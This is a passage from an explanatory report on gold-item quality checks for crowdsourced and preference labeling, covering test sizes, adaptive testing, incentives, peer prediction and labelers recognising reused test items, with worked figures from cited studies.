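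On the football data, the best k was surprisingly close to the simple bias model's prediction. On the price data, the best k was somewhat larger than predicted, perhaps because the students differed in ways the model left out, but using the predicted k hardly increased the error.

The two crowds also made different kinds of mistakes. Every student tended to guess prices too low, so a model that accounted for bias worked much better than one that only let variances differ. The football forecasters had no systematic bias, but some forecasters' predictions scattered more than others', so the variance model worked better for them. The model with both was best when each person answered many items, but with few answers per person it could do worse than a simpler model because it had too much to estimate. A buyer therefore needs some gold answers to find out which kind of mistake its labelers make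 before choosing a model.

In these experiments, each person answered at most a few dozen items, and the best k at that scale is below 10. The recommendations for hundreds or thousands of tasks rest on the theory, since the simulations only went up to about 100 tasks.

### How far the rule carries over

The square-root rule is for numerical estimates, while many AI labels are choices between two answers. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, one reviewer asked for an extension to labels chosen from a list. Liu and colleagues replied that for a standard model of such labels, their newer results again gave a best k proportional to √ℓ, with a multiplier that depends on the model. The reviewer also objected that they had given everyone the same number of tasks, when in most crowds a few people do most of the work.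 They answered that their results should extend to unequal workloads. One way would be to apply the rule to each person separately, which would give about 4 gold items to someone who does 25 tasks and about 49 to someone who does 2,500.

The rule also assumes that the buyer keeps every labeler and corrects or weights their answers. A buyer who only wants to dismiss guessers needs the same number of gold answers whatever ℓ is. The 13-item test for guessers takes up 13 percent of 100 tasks but about half a percent of 2,500. In both cases, the gold share should fall as each labeler does more tasks.

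Both calculations allow for biased or noisy labelers but assume that they don't change over time. If a labeler gets tired, hands the account to someone else, or behaves well only until they think the tests are over, early gold answers are weak evidence about later work, and the buyer has to keep testing.

As a rough calculation, suppose a careful labeler has a probability λ of starting to guess after any task, and the buyer needs about six gold answers to notice. At a gold share of g, the labeler does about 6/g tasks before the buyer finds out. If a guessed task wastes as much work as a gold one, the buyer loses a fraction of about g + 6λ/g of the work, which is smallest when g = √(6λ). That is 24 percent if labelers lapse once in 100 tasks, 8 percent for once in 1,000, and 2.4 percent for once in 10,000. The best share no longer depends on the total amount of work, so a flat share makes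 sense for labelers who can lapse at any time. Setting it requires knowing the lapse rate, which few buyers have measured.

### Testing each labeler as much as needed

Bragg and colleagues had a program decide before every task whether to test the labeler, instead of fixing a share in advance. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for making a series of choices when something important is hidden, in this case the labeler's accuracy.

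1. It assumes that each new labeler belongs to either a skilled or an unskilled group, and starts with a probability for each based on the labelers it has seen so far.
2. Before each task, it chooses to give a gold item, give an ordinary item, or dismiss the labeler and hire another.
3. After a gold answer, it updates the probability that the labeler is skilled. It learns nothing about accuracy from an ordinary answer, because it doesn't know which answer is right.
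4. After every task, it allows for a small chance that the labeler has begun to guess. Its confidence therefore fades until the next gold item.
5. It chooses the action with the best expected result over the rest of the labeler's stay, including the chance that the labeler will soon leave anyway.

The buyer states the lowest accuracy it would accept, and the program uses this to set the penalty for wrong labels. A right label earns 1 point. If the buyer wants at least 75 percent accuracy, a wrong label loses 3 points, so a labeler with exactly that accuracy averages zero points.

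Suppose half of new labelers are right 90 percent of the time and half 60 percent of the time, and that a right label is worth 1 point and a wrong one −3. Before any test, a new labeler's label has an expected value of zero. One right gold answer raises the probability that the labeler is skilled from 50 to 60 percent, and the expected value of their next label to 0.12 points. A wrong answer lowers the probability to 20 percent and the expected value to −0.36. Wald's sequential test updates its evidence in the same way, but the buyer has to choose its error rates, whereas here the values of right and wrong labels determine when testing stops.

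At first the program has no estimates of how many labelers are skilled, how accurate each group is, or how often people lapse or leave. It therefore starts with a conventional policy chosen by the buyer and switches to its own policy as it estimates these quantities.

In simulations with budgets of 4,000 tasks, Bragg and colleagues compared the program with a flat policy that used 4 gold items in every 20 tasks and dismissed labelers below the desired accuracy. The program scored significantly more points whether 80, 50 or 20 percent of the labelers were skilled, even though it followed the flat policy for roughly the first quarter of the budget and some of the time from then until about halfway. Its advantage grew when the buyer demanded higher accuracy.

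The program tested new labelers several times, then gave about one gold item in six tasks, with more after a wrong answer. That rate, about 17 percent, is well within the usual range. But the simulated labelers had a 1 percent chance of lapsing into guessing after every task, so most of those who stayed for 100 tasks would be guessing by the end. When labelers never lapsed, the best policy was to do all the testing at the start.

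Bragg and colleagues then replayed three sets of answers recorded on Mechanical Turk, in which people matched a phrase in a sentence to the right Wikipedia article. Because they had shuffled each person's answers, accuracy couldn't drift over time, and they replaced the flat policy with a single entry test of seven gold items. They excluded labelers who got more than one wrong. The desired accuracy was 85 percent. The gold shares below assume that any budget that didn't produce ordinary labels went on tests.

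| Data set | Accuracy of labels with no testing | With the entry test | With the adaptive program | Gold share with the entry test | With the adaptive program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 79.8% | 87.5% | 90.8% | 25% | 31% |
| Rajpal | 84.9% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 14% | 23% |
| LinTag | 76.3% | 78.4% | 79.6% | 29% | 69% |

The adaptive program earned 111 percent more points than the entry test on LinWiki and 35 percent more on Rajpal. On LinTag every policy lost points, but the program lost about a third as many as the entry test. The 111 percent figure exaggerates the improvement in the data because each wrong label subtracts almost six points. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, with 8 percent fewer labels.

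The program achieved this with more gold than the entry test used. On LinTag, where few labelers reached 85 percent accuracy, it spent over two thirds of the budget on finding out whom to dismiss. A flat 20 percent can therefore be too low for a poor crowd as well as too high for a good one. The gain was largest on LinWiki because some inaccurate labelers there answered many questions. In the other two data sets, inaccurate labelers tended to leave early on their own, so dismissing them helped less.

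The adaptive method, like any test that stops early, is of little use to a buyer who receives labels in weekly batches. Bragg and colleagues also restrict it to questions with objectively right answers.

### The mix of answers among the gold items

A well-chosen gold share can still give misleading results if too many gold items have the same correct answer. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) tested this on CrowdFlower, where labelers marked products returned by an online retailer's search engine as matching the search, not matching, off topic or spam. About 83 percent of the ordinary items were "not matching".

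Le and colleagues ran five versions of the job, which differed only in the gold items. The share of gold items whose answer was "not matching" ranged from 8 to 84 percent. Each labeler had to pass 20 gold items to begin, then saw 5 more for every 20 ordinary ones. Labelers who got a gold item wrong were shown the right answer and an explanation.

| Gold items with the answer "not matching" | Average accuracy of individual labelers | How often a "not matching" label was right |
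|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 91.5% |

Individual accuracy was higher in versions whose gold items more closely resembled the ordinary ones, but this was partly because labelers had learned to expect "not matching". Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 83 percent, better than the average labeler in any version. The majority vote of five labelers was most accurate, at 87.7 percent, when the gold items were split almost evenly between "matching" and "not matching", compared with 85 percent when 84 percent of them were "not matching". Only 17 to 37 labelers passed the training in each version, and Le and colleagues report no significance tests, so this gap of under three points is weak evidence for an even split.

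The argument for balance is stronger when the purpose is to catch careless labelers. If 84 percent of the gold items have the same answer, a labeler who always gives that answer has a 79 percent chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right. With two equally common answers, the chance is about 5 percent, the same as for someone who guesses. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises buyers to use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Appen also lets buyers hide the correct answers from labelers, which keeps labelers from learning what to expect from the gold items, but also from using them to learn the task.

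But accuracy on a balanced gold set differs from accuracy on the real work. Suppose a labeler is right on 95 percent of the products that don't match and 60 percent of those that do. They would score about 78 percent on a gold set split evenly between the two, but 89 percent on ordinary items, of which 83 percent don't match. CVAT therefore recommends a random sample of the data, because it aims to estimate the quality of the whole data set. A buyer who wants to catch careless people and also measure quality can use balanced gold items, score each type of answer separately, and weight the scores by how common each answer is in the ordinary data. Each score then rests on only part of the gold answers, so a labeler with ten gold items split evenly between two answers has five for each.

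## How do gold items work when the label is a preference?

A gold item needs a correct answer, and many comparisons between two model replies don't have one. If 60 of 100 careful people would choose reply A and 40 would choose B, someone who chooses B may well have read both replies closely. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a proposal to collect preferences from ordinary users of language models, lists known-answer tasks among the usual quality checks but adds that preference data often has no true labels.

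In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues treat a careful labeler's choice as a random draw from the population's split and a careless choice as a coin toss. The expert who writes the answer key is also making a draw. Suppose a share p of careful people would choose A, the expert would choose A with probability p_e, and a labeler takes a fraction η of the comparisons seriously. The labeler then agrees with the expert with probability

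½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

The table applies this to three kinds of comparison, assuming the expert's choices split the same way as everyone else's. The last two columns use the earlier test-length formula with a 5 percent error rate in each direction.

| How careful people split | A careful labeler agrees with the expert | Checks to tell them from a guesser | Checks to tell them from someone who guesses a fifth of the time |
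|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 11 | 190 |
| 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 170 | 4,100 |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 6,800 | 170,000 |

These numbers are worse than the 100 to 500 inspected labels mentioned earlier, because that figure was for an ideal test in which the tester knew how people split on each comparison. A company could use the majority answer of several experts as the key, but even if that key always matched the popular choice, telling a careful labeler from a guesser would take about 265 comparisons on which people split 60 to 40.

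Sometimes the buyer can decide what the right answer is. If the written instructions say that a reply must never name a private individual, a labeler who prefers a reply that names one is wrong, and a gold item works as it does for labeling photographs of cyclists. But if the buyer wants to learn what people like, gold items penalise labelers with minority tastes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with the designers' own gold labels as one way to validate preference data, and finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

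### Choosing comparisons with a near-certain answer

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues suggest avoiding close comparisons. They run an existing reward model over the unlabeled pairs and convert each pair's two scores into the probability P that a person would prefer the first reply. The pair's certainty is 2·|P − ½|, which is 0 when P is ½ and approaches 1 as P nears 0 or 1. The pairs with the highest certainty become candidate gold items, and human experts remove any that look doubtful.

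They tested whether a reward model's confidence predicted its agreement with recorded labels, using a model from the Skywork series and six preference data sets. On most of the six, the model's choices matched more than 90 percent of the labels for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Agreement was lower for the most certain half and lowest across all pairs. Two smaller reward models showed the same pattern.

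That is encouraging, but the test was somewhat easier than a company's real task. In one of the six data sets, UltraFeedback, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people. In another, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, and in a third they dropped every pair that people had called a tie. A company choosing gold items from raw pairs can't discard the ties, because it doesn't have the labels yet.

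With 90 percent agreement, the key may also contain mistakes. If the company took its 50 gold items straight from the model, as many as five could have the wrong answer, so the experts' filter matters, though some of the disagreements will be errors in the recorded labels. The company can also watch for gold items that otherwise strong labelers keep failing.

### The experiment on Prolific

Liu and colleagues then tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person chose the safer of two replies in nine comparisons, seven ordinary and two gold. Anyone who got both gold items right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check would look much like the other questions.

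Half of the participants saw two real gold items, pairs of responses to which a reward model gave a probability above 0.9999. The other half saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys. The researchers then compared how well people who passed and people who failed did on the seven ordinary items.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
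|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| "Select this response" | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real gold items are better at picking out good labelers. Their experiment points that way but is too small to establish it. The difference between the two gaps is 4.1 points, or about 0.3 of a question out of the seven ordinary items each person answered. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about five points, even if equal numbers of people had passed and failed.

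Two gold items also provide very little information about any one person. A guesser gets both right a quarter of the time, while someone who is 90 percent accurate misses at least one 19 percent of the time. Because everyone saw the same two pairs, the result may also partly depend on which pairs were chosen.

The seven ordinary items also had fairly clear answers. The researchers needed something to score them against, so they used only pairs where a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who judge obvious pairs correctly also take care over close ones.

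### What near-certain items miss

Liu and colleagues ask for gold items that have certain answers and also resemble the ordinary items. These two requirements conflict. In a data set where most comparisons are close, a pair with a probability of 0.9999 is unusual, and a labeler may notice that one reply is much worse than the other.

A labeler can pass a gold check with little effort, even without suspecting a test. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons in a job are obvious at a glance, and a labeler gets 95 percent of those right and guesses at random on the rest. If the gold items all come from the obvious tenth, the labeler will score about 95 percent no matter how many are used, even though nine tenths of their labels are random.

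The obvious pairs are also the ones where labels are least useful. When a reward model already gives the better reply a probability of 0.9999, a correct label produces a loss of 0.0001, and the model learns almost nothing from it. A company buys preference labels mainly for pairs its current model is unsure about.

A company could accept slightly less certainty in exchange for gold items that take some reading. If careful people choose the keyed answer 90 percent of the time instead of 95, catching a guesser takes only about four more gold answers. A useful item might have two fluent replies of similar length, one of which gives the wrong dose in its third paragraph. A reward model might not rank such a pair highly, so an expert would probably have to write it.

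The reward model's mistakes are harder to handle. If it has learned to favour long or confident replies, it will assign high confidence to the wrong answer for pairs in which the longer reply is worse, and those pairs will enter the candidate list with that answer. Comparing the model with recorded human labels may not expose the problem, since the model may have learned the bias from people who preferred long replies. An expert who skims the candidates could make the same mistake, and the gold set would then reward labelers for sharing the bias. Experts should therefore answer the candidates without seeing the model's choice, which requires at least one trusted judgment for every candidate they examine.

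### Asking the same question twice

A company can also measure care without an answer key. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes repeating some comparisons and checking whether the labeler gives the same answer both times. Liu and colleagues assume that two careless answers match half the time and that two careful answers match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ measures how often even a careful person wavers. A labeler who takes a fraction η of the comparisons seriously then gives matching answers with probability

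½ + η(1 − δ)/2

The formula no longer depends on how the population splits. If δ is 0.1, a careful labeler gives matching answers 95 percent of the time, even on comparisons that divide everyone else. The test-length formula then gives about 7 repeated items to tell this person from a guesser, and 107 to tell them from someone who guesses a fifth of the time. Each repeat requires one extra label but no expert time.

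This advantage depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues argue that it should be, and set it at 0.02 when calculating what a company gains from better checks. If δ were 0.5, a company would need about 860 repeats to detect someone who guesses a fifth of the time. People may waver most on close comparisons, where a company most needs an alternative to gold items.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give reasons to expect a lot of wavering. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In a well-known 1964 study, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably less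 affected, and worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

They also found that inconsistency in two data sets of people's ratings of AI output leaned in particular directions rather than cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some verdicts, because one or two votes can decide a close majority. Still, a consistency filter can change what is learned from the data, and there is no answer key to show whether the new verdicts are better.

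A labeler can also be consistent without being accurate. One who always picks the longer reply will make the same choice each time an item is repeated, even if the order of the two replies is swapped. Swapping would only expose a labeler who always picks the first reply. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the company meant "emotionally supportive". That rater is honest and consistent, so repeating items will never reveal the misunderstanding. A hostile labeler who follows a fixed rule would also pass the repeated items.

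Some researchers ask for written reasons instead. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a data set about what personal information AI agents should share, required labelers recruited through Prolific to explain every preference. An AI judge scored how specific each explanation was. The researchers reviewed labelers with many poor explanations by hand, and if they confirmed that the work was bad, they removed everything that person had submitted. This method needs no answer key and gives the reviewer an explanation to check. But a labeler who pastes the task into a chatbot can get a specific explanation along with the answer.

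### Why a bonus leads labelers towards the pass mark

All these checks become weaker when labelers adjust their effort to them. As described earlier, when passing earns a bonus, the variance of the result shrinks only as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold answers. This variance costs the company money, because risk-averse labelers want higher pay if bad luck can take the bonus away.

The reason is that extra effort pays only when it might change the result. In the simplest version of the model, each gold answer gives a score that typically differs by 1 from the labeler's true quality, θ. The company pays a bonus W if the average of n scores reaches a pass mark, τ. The labeler's gain from a small improvement in quality is then proportional to

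W · √(n/2π) · e^(−n(θ − τ)²/2)

This is a bell curve centred on the pass mark, and it gets taller and narrower as n grows. The labeler settles above the mark, at the point where the gain from a little more effort just equals its cost. That cost doesn't depend on n, and solving for θ gives

θ − τ = √((ln n + a)/n)

where a depends on the size of the bonus and the cost of effort. A longer test measures quality more precisely, with a typical error of 1/√n, but the labeler uses up most of that precision by moving closer to the mark. The safety margin grows only from √(ln 10 + a) typical errors with 10 gold answers to √(ln 100 + a) with 100. Taking a = 0 as an example:

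| Gold answers | Safety margin, in typical errors | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if the labeler kept the quality chosen for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.6% | less than one in a million |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.4% | practically zero |

In earlier economic theory, the company's loss from a bonus scheme shrinks exponentially, but this result assumes that people choose from a short list of effort levels. A labeler who can only be careful or careless will stay careful even if the margin is slightly smaller. If labelers can ease off by any amount, as most people presumably can, the slower rate applies.

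Liu and colleagues also analysed pay that rises steadily with the score. The loss then shrinks as 1/n, so going from 10 to 100 checked answers cuts it tenfold, compared with about 4.5 times for the bonus. They proved that no other form of pay can improve on this rate. If the labeler is indifferent to risk, there is no loss even with one checked answer. However, according to the follow-up paper on golden questions, pay by score gives the company less precise control over the quality labelers choose.

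The clarity of the items matters as well as their number. For labelers who are careful 80 percent of the time, the formulas imply that one comparison with a 95 to 5 split is as informative as about 17 comparisons with a 75 to 25 split. In theory, this favors near-certain gold items, but only if labelers work equally hard on every kind of comparison.

Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred golden questions, but they use n for both the size of the gold set and the number of answers on which they judge a labeler, so the range could refer to either. A company can choose the two numbers separately. Experts could check a gold set of a few tens of questions in a day or two. Collecting that many gold answers from each labeler would take up a large part of a 100-task job, so the company would have to add up results over several weeks. Going from 100 to 1,000 answers would cut the loss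 less than fourfold, which is rarely worth the extra labels.

### Paying labelers to agree with each other

Because trusted answers are expensive, economists have looked for ways to pay labelers according to how well their answers match those of other labelers, an approach called peer prediction. If everyone else is careful, a careful labeler will match them more often than a lazy one and so earn more. But if everyone else picks the longer reply, a labeler earns more by doing the same.

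*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares such schemes with a simpler one, in which the buyer has a trusted person check a random share of the answers, pays for agreement with that person, and pays a flat amount for the unchecked answers. Its main example is students grading each other's essays, where lazy graders can agree with each other by judging only length and formatting, which they can see at a glance.

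Suppose a checked answer earns a dollar if it is right, and unchecked answers earn flat pay. Comparing two replies carefully takes 4 cents' worth of effort and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, while always picking the longer reply gives the right answer half the time. Careful work then raises a labeler's chance of earning the dollar on a checked answer by 40 percentage points. Checking 10 percent of the answers therefore covers the cost of the effort, since 0.10 × $0.40 is 4 cents.

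Now suppose unchecked answers earn a dollar whenever they match another labeler's. Two careful labelers agree 82 percent of the time, but two who always pick the longer reply agree every time. The company has to check about 38 percent of the answers before a careful crowd earns more than a lazy one, after accounting for effort. Paying for agreement nearly quadruples the checking needed, because the checks must now offset the extra money labelers earn from agreement by picking the longer reply.

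Gao and colleagues compared how many spot checks are needed under flat pay and under peer payment. With flat pay, enough checks make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do. They proved that every general-purpose peer-payment scheme they knew of needs at least as many checks to make honesty the most rewarding outcome for everyone. They had also used spot checks with flat pay in a large university class for three years and reported that the checks worked well. Experiments with peer payment have had mixed results, with participants answering honestly in some and colluding in another.

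Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the result depends on how Gao and colleagues set up the problem. Gao and colleagues fixed the reward for a checked answer, but a buyer who doubles that reward can halve the share of answers checked. In the example, paying two dollars for a right answer would cut the share to 5 percent, though it would also make labelers' pay more uncertain. Gao and colleagues also added up pay task by task, whereas a tournament that pays people by rank can get more effort for the same money. They also assumed that lazy labelers all see the same low-effort signal and so agree perfectly.

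Peer payment did much better when Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers who guessed independently whenever they were lazy. With five workers on each task and moderate effort, the two simplest agreement schemes motivated workers better than checking 60 percent of the answers against the truth. Several more elaborate schemes did slightly worse than checking 50 percent. All the agreement schemes did badly when most workers made little effort, because matching other workers' guesses is mostly luck.

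The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether lazy labelers make the same mistakes. For preference labels, they probably do. Xu and colleagues point out that it is easier to judge how authoritative a reply sounds than whether it is true, and that labels based on how it sounds may encourage models to make things up. A company that pays labelers for agreement on such tasks would reward them for favoring authoritative-sounding replies, which they can all do without reading the replies properly.

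### A few trusted checks for many labelers

Random checks require more expert work as the workforce grows. Checking one answer from each of 1,000 labelers takes 1,000 expert judgments. Reusable gold items avoid much of this work. In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) object that gold sets take time to build, make people do extra work and can leak when workers compare notes. They propose a tree of supervision instead.

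At the top of the hierarchy, the trusted supervisor redoes one task from each of, say, 10 labelers. Each of those labelers redoes one task from each of 10 others, who each do the same for 10 more. Nobody knows which tasks are shared. A labeler who disagrees with the person above on the shared task is penalized. With three levels of labelers, 10 trusted judgments supervise 1,110 people. If everyone does 10 tasks, 1,100 of the 11,100 labels, all from the upper two levels, repeat others' work, which is about the same overhead as a 10 percent gold share.

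The incentive passes down the tree one level at a time. The labelers directly below the supervisor have a reason to be accurate, so their answers are a fair check on the next level, and so on. The penalty has to be large enough to allow for mistakes by the person above. If each labeler does k tasks, ε is the highest error rate the company will accept, and s is the extra effort per task, relative to the reduction in errors, that it takes to improve at that point, the penalty C must satisfy

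C ≥ k·s / (1 − 2ε)

With an error rate of 10 percent, the penalty has to be 25 percent larger than if a flawless supervisor checked everyone. The penalty doesn't have to grow as the tree gets deeper, so the company can add levels without adding trusted checks. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that the scheme also works when labelers differ in skill, provided they are good enough on average.

Labelers must know which level they are on. Otherwise, they could all give the same answer to everything, since in a large tree the supervisor checks hardly anyone directly. Once people on the top level know they are there, they have a reason to be honest, and so does everyone below them. Gao and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version, note that to achieve this the scheme has to treat people differently from the start.

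De Alfaro and colleagues assume tasks with objectively checkable answers, which is a problem for preferences. If careful people split 60 to 40, the minority's choices count as errors and ε is at least 0.4, so the penalty must be five times as large as with a flawless supervisor. At an even split, no penalty is large enough. The company could use only comparisons on which almost everyone agrees as the shared tasks, but then labelers would again have little reason to work hard on the close ones.

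The proof also assumes that everyone wants to earn as much as possible for as little effort as possible. A hostile labeler on the top level of the example tree would accept the penalty and could punish honest answers from the 10 labelers below. Those 10 would then have a reason to copy the false answers, and the effect could spread to the 100 below them. A single hostile labeler could corrupt a tenth of the workforce, and the supervisor would see only one disagreement.

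## What happens when labelers recognise the gold items?

A person or AI model that recognises a gold item can answer it carefully and hurry through everything else. A correct answer then shows that the labeler can do the task, but gives the buyer no information about the labeler's work on ordinary items. The recognition rate, ρ, is the probability that a labeler can tell a gold item from an ordinary one. If ρ is 0.6, on average only 4 of the company's 10 gold answers per labeler test how the labeler treats ordinary items. In general, n gold answers provide an average of n(1 − ρ) such tests.

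### What recognition costs

Even n(1 − ρ) is optimistic when the buyer is looking for careless labelers, because the buyer can't tell which gold items a labeler recognised. Suppose a labeler guesses on ordinary items but is right 90 percent of the time on gold items they recognise. Their accuracy on gold is then 50 + 40ρ percent, which approaches a careful labeler's 90 percent as ρ rises. The table uses the earlier test-length formula, with a 5 percent error rate in each direction.

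| Recognition rate | Gold answers needed if the buyer could ignore recognised items | Gold answers actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 11 |
| 25% | 14 | 19 |
| 50% | 22 | 39 |
| 75% | 43 | 133 |
| 90% | 108 | 708 |

This fits Liu and colleagues' small Prolific experiment, in which hidden checks seemed to separate good labelers from poor ones better than obvious checks did.

The simple rule does hold for hostile labelers if one false gold answer is enough for dismissal. They never lie on gold items they recognise, so no number of gold items will catch a hostile labeler who recognises all of them. If a labeler recognises a fraction ρ of the gold items and lies on a fraction ε of the tasks they don't recognise as gold, catching them takes about 3/(ε(1 − ρ)) gold answers. For lies on 10 percent of tasks and a recognition rate of 80 percent, that is 150 answers instead of 30. Sarmenta's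 bound on the damage also rises fivefold. With 5 hostile labelers in 100, up to about 1 percent of the labels the company accepts could be false, instead of about 0.2 percent.

False suspicion helps the buyer. A careless labeler who wrongly takes a third of the ordinary items for tests will do that third properly.

A buyer can look for recognition by comparing accuracy on heavily used gold items with accuracy on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose labelers as a group give 500 answers on each set, and get 92 percent right on the heavily used items and 84 percent right on the new ones. Chance would typically move that eight-point gap by only about two points, so the labelers have probably learned some of the heavily used items.

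### How often each item comes round

Labelers may recognise a gold item simply because it keeps coming back. Suppose a larger job has 200 workers doing 500 tasks each, with a 10 percent gold share. That makes 10,000 gold answers and 90,000 ordinary ones. With a gold set of 100, each gold item appears 100 times. If the company buys three labels for every ordinary item, each of those appears only three times. The company would need about 3,300 gold items for each to appear that rarely.

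For m distinct ordinary items and a gold share of g, the number of distinct gold items needed is

m · g / (1 − g)

A 10 percent gold share means one gold item for every nine ordinary ones. To stay hidden in this way, the gold set has to grow with the data, so a job ten times as large needs about 33,000 gold items. The square-root rule lowers the share. It requires about 21 gold answers instead of 50 from a labeler who does 500 tasks, which would cut the gold set for the original job to 1,400.

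It takes far fewer items to make sure no labeler sees the same one twice. Each person answers 50 gold items, so a set of 100 is plenty if the company records who has seen what. If it draws items at random without a record, about 10 of each person's 50 will be repeats.

Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, chose the size of their gold set so that a single worker would be unlikely to see the same gold item twice. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to judge the web sources behind claims in Wikidata, a public database. Each task showed six sources, two of them gold. The researchers estimated the most tasks any one worker would do, then calculated the chance that this worker would see no repeats. With 45 gold items out of every 385 sources, the chance was 90 percent, and adding more barely improved it. But gold items made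 up a third of the answers and only 12 percent of the sources, so each one appeared almost four times as often as an ordinary source, and workers who told each other which sources they had seen could still identify the gold items.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini found that cooperating workers could detect reused gold items. Common countermeasures, including automatically generated gold, did not stop this. However, the workers in their experiment did not neglect the non-gold questions.

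Many airports test their screeners by showing them X-ray images of weapons that aren't really there. Where the test is a stored image of a whole bag, the European Union (2023) requires a library large enough that a screener can reasonably expect not to see the same image again within 12 months. It also forbids any sign that a test is coming. Like the calculation for Wikidata, the library rule protects against one person remembering the test items.

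### Planting known errors

Having experts write 3,300 gold items from scratch would be expensive. Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Programmatic Gold* (2011). As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method starts with items that people have already labeled and uses a manual audit to choose how to change them. The buyer can look for the mistakes labelers tend to make, then have a program plant known errors that test for those mistakes. The buyer knows the right answers because it knows what the program changed.

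Suppose an expert has checked 330 medical replies, and a program makes ten altered copies of each, with errors such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Pairing each copy with its original gives 3,300 gold items from 330 trusted judgments. The answer key marks the original as better, and this is right even if the expert missed a flaw in the original, because the copy has the same flaw plus the planted error.

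Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues write in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that the results of Oleson's team indicate the method can raise the proportion of gold and produce high-quality data without extra cost. But originals are still repeated. If 10,000 gold answers come from 330 originals, each original appears about 30 times, ten times as often as an ordinary reply. Two replies that differ in a single number also look like a test. The company could have the copies reworded, but that might improve the flawed reply or add a new flaw, so experts would have to check the pair again.

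Airport scanners have a similar problem. Many of them project a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's belongings, so the background is new every time, but the combination can look wrong. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a study in which 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images from the airport where they worked. After adjustment for how the images were sampled, 24 percent had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object. Screeners also often complained that the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. About 34 percent had at least one of these problems.

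When the scanner projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, 65 percent of the images had a fault or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8 percent when it projected the weapon into a bag. By analogy, a planted error is probably easier to hide in a long, untidy reply than in a short one.

The screeners knew that every image was a test, so these figures aren't recognition rates. When asked for an overall impression, they rated only 14 percent of the images as artificial. But if labelers did recognise 34 percent of gold items, the test for a guesser would need about 24 gold answers instead of 11.

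### Retiring old items and producing new ones

A company can also keep replacing its gold items. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application filed in 2012, describes a system that does this automatically. An ordinary item joins the gold set when enough labelers, for example three, agree on the answer and have good enough records. The system removes the item after a fixed time or number of uses.

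Retiring gold items limits how well labelers can get to know any one of them, but the company then needs a steady supply of replacements. If it retires each item after 20 uses, collecting 10,000 answers to gold items requires 500 items over the whole job, though only a fraction of them have to be in use at once.

Google's system also removes items that seem too subjective. It scores a yes-or-no question by doubling the share of labelers who gave the less common answer, so the score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. The system drops any item that scores above a chosen limit. An item with an 80 to 20 split scores 0.4, but that score can't show whether the question is a matter of taste or a hard question that careless people get wrong. Hard questions with definite answers make very good gold items, so before dropping an item, a company should check whether its most reliable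 labelers also disagree.

The rule for admitting items has a more serious flaw. If three labelers with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃ give the same answer, the application suggests calculating the confidence in it as

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)

This is the probability that at least one of three independent labelers is right, and it takes no account of the fact that they agreed. If three people guess between two options and happen to agree, their answer is right half the time, but the formula gives 87.5 percent. For independent labelers and two equally likely answers, the correct probability is

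a₁a₂a₃ / [a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)]

With three labelers who are each 60 percent accurate, this gives 77 percent, while Google's formula gives 94 percent. The difference almost disappears when all three are 90 percent accurate. A company that follows the application with inaccurate labelers would put many wrong answers into its gold set and penalise people who answer those questions correctly.

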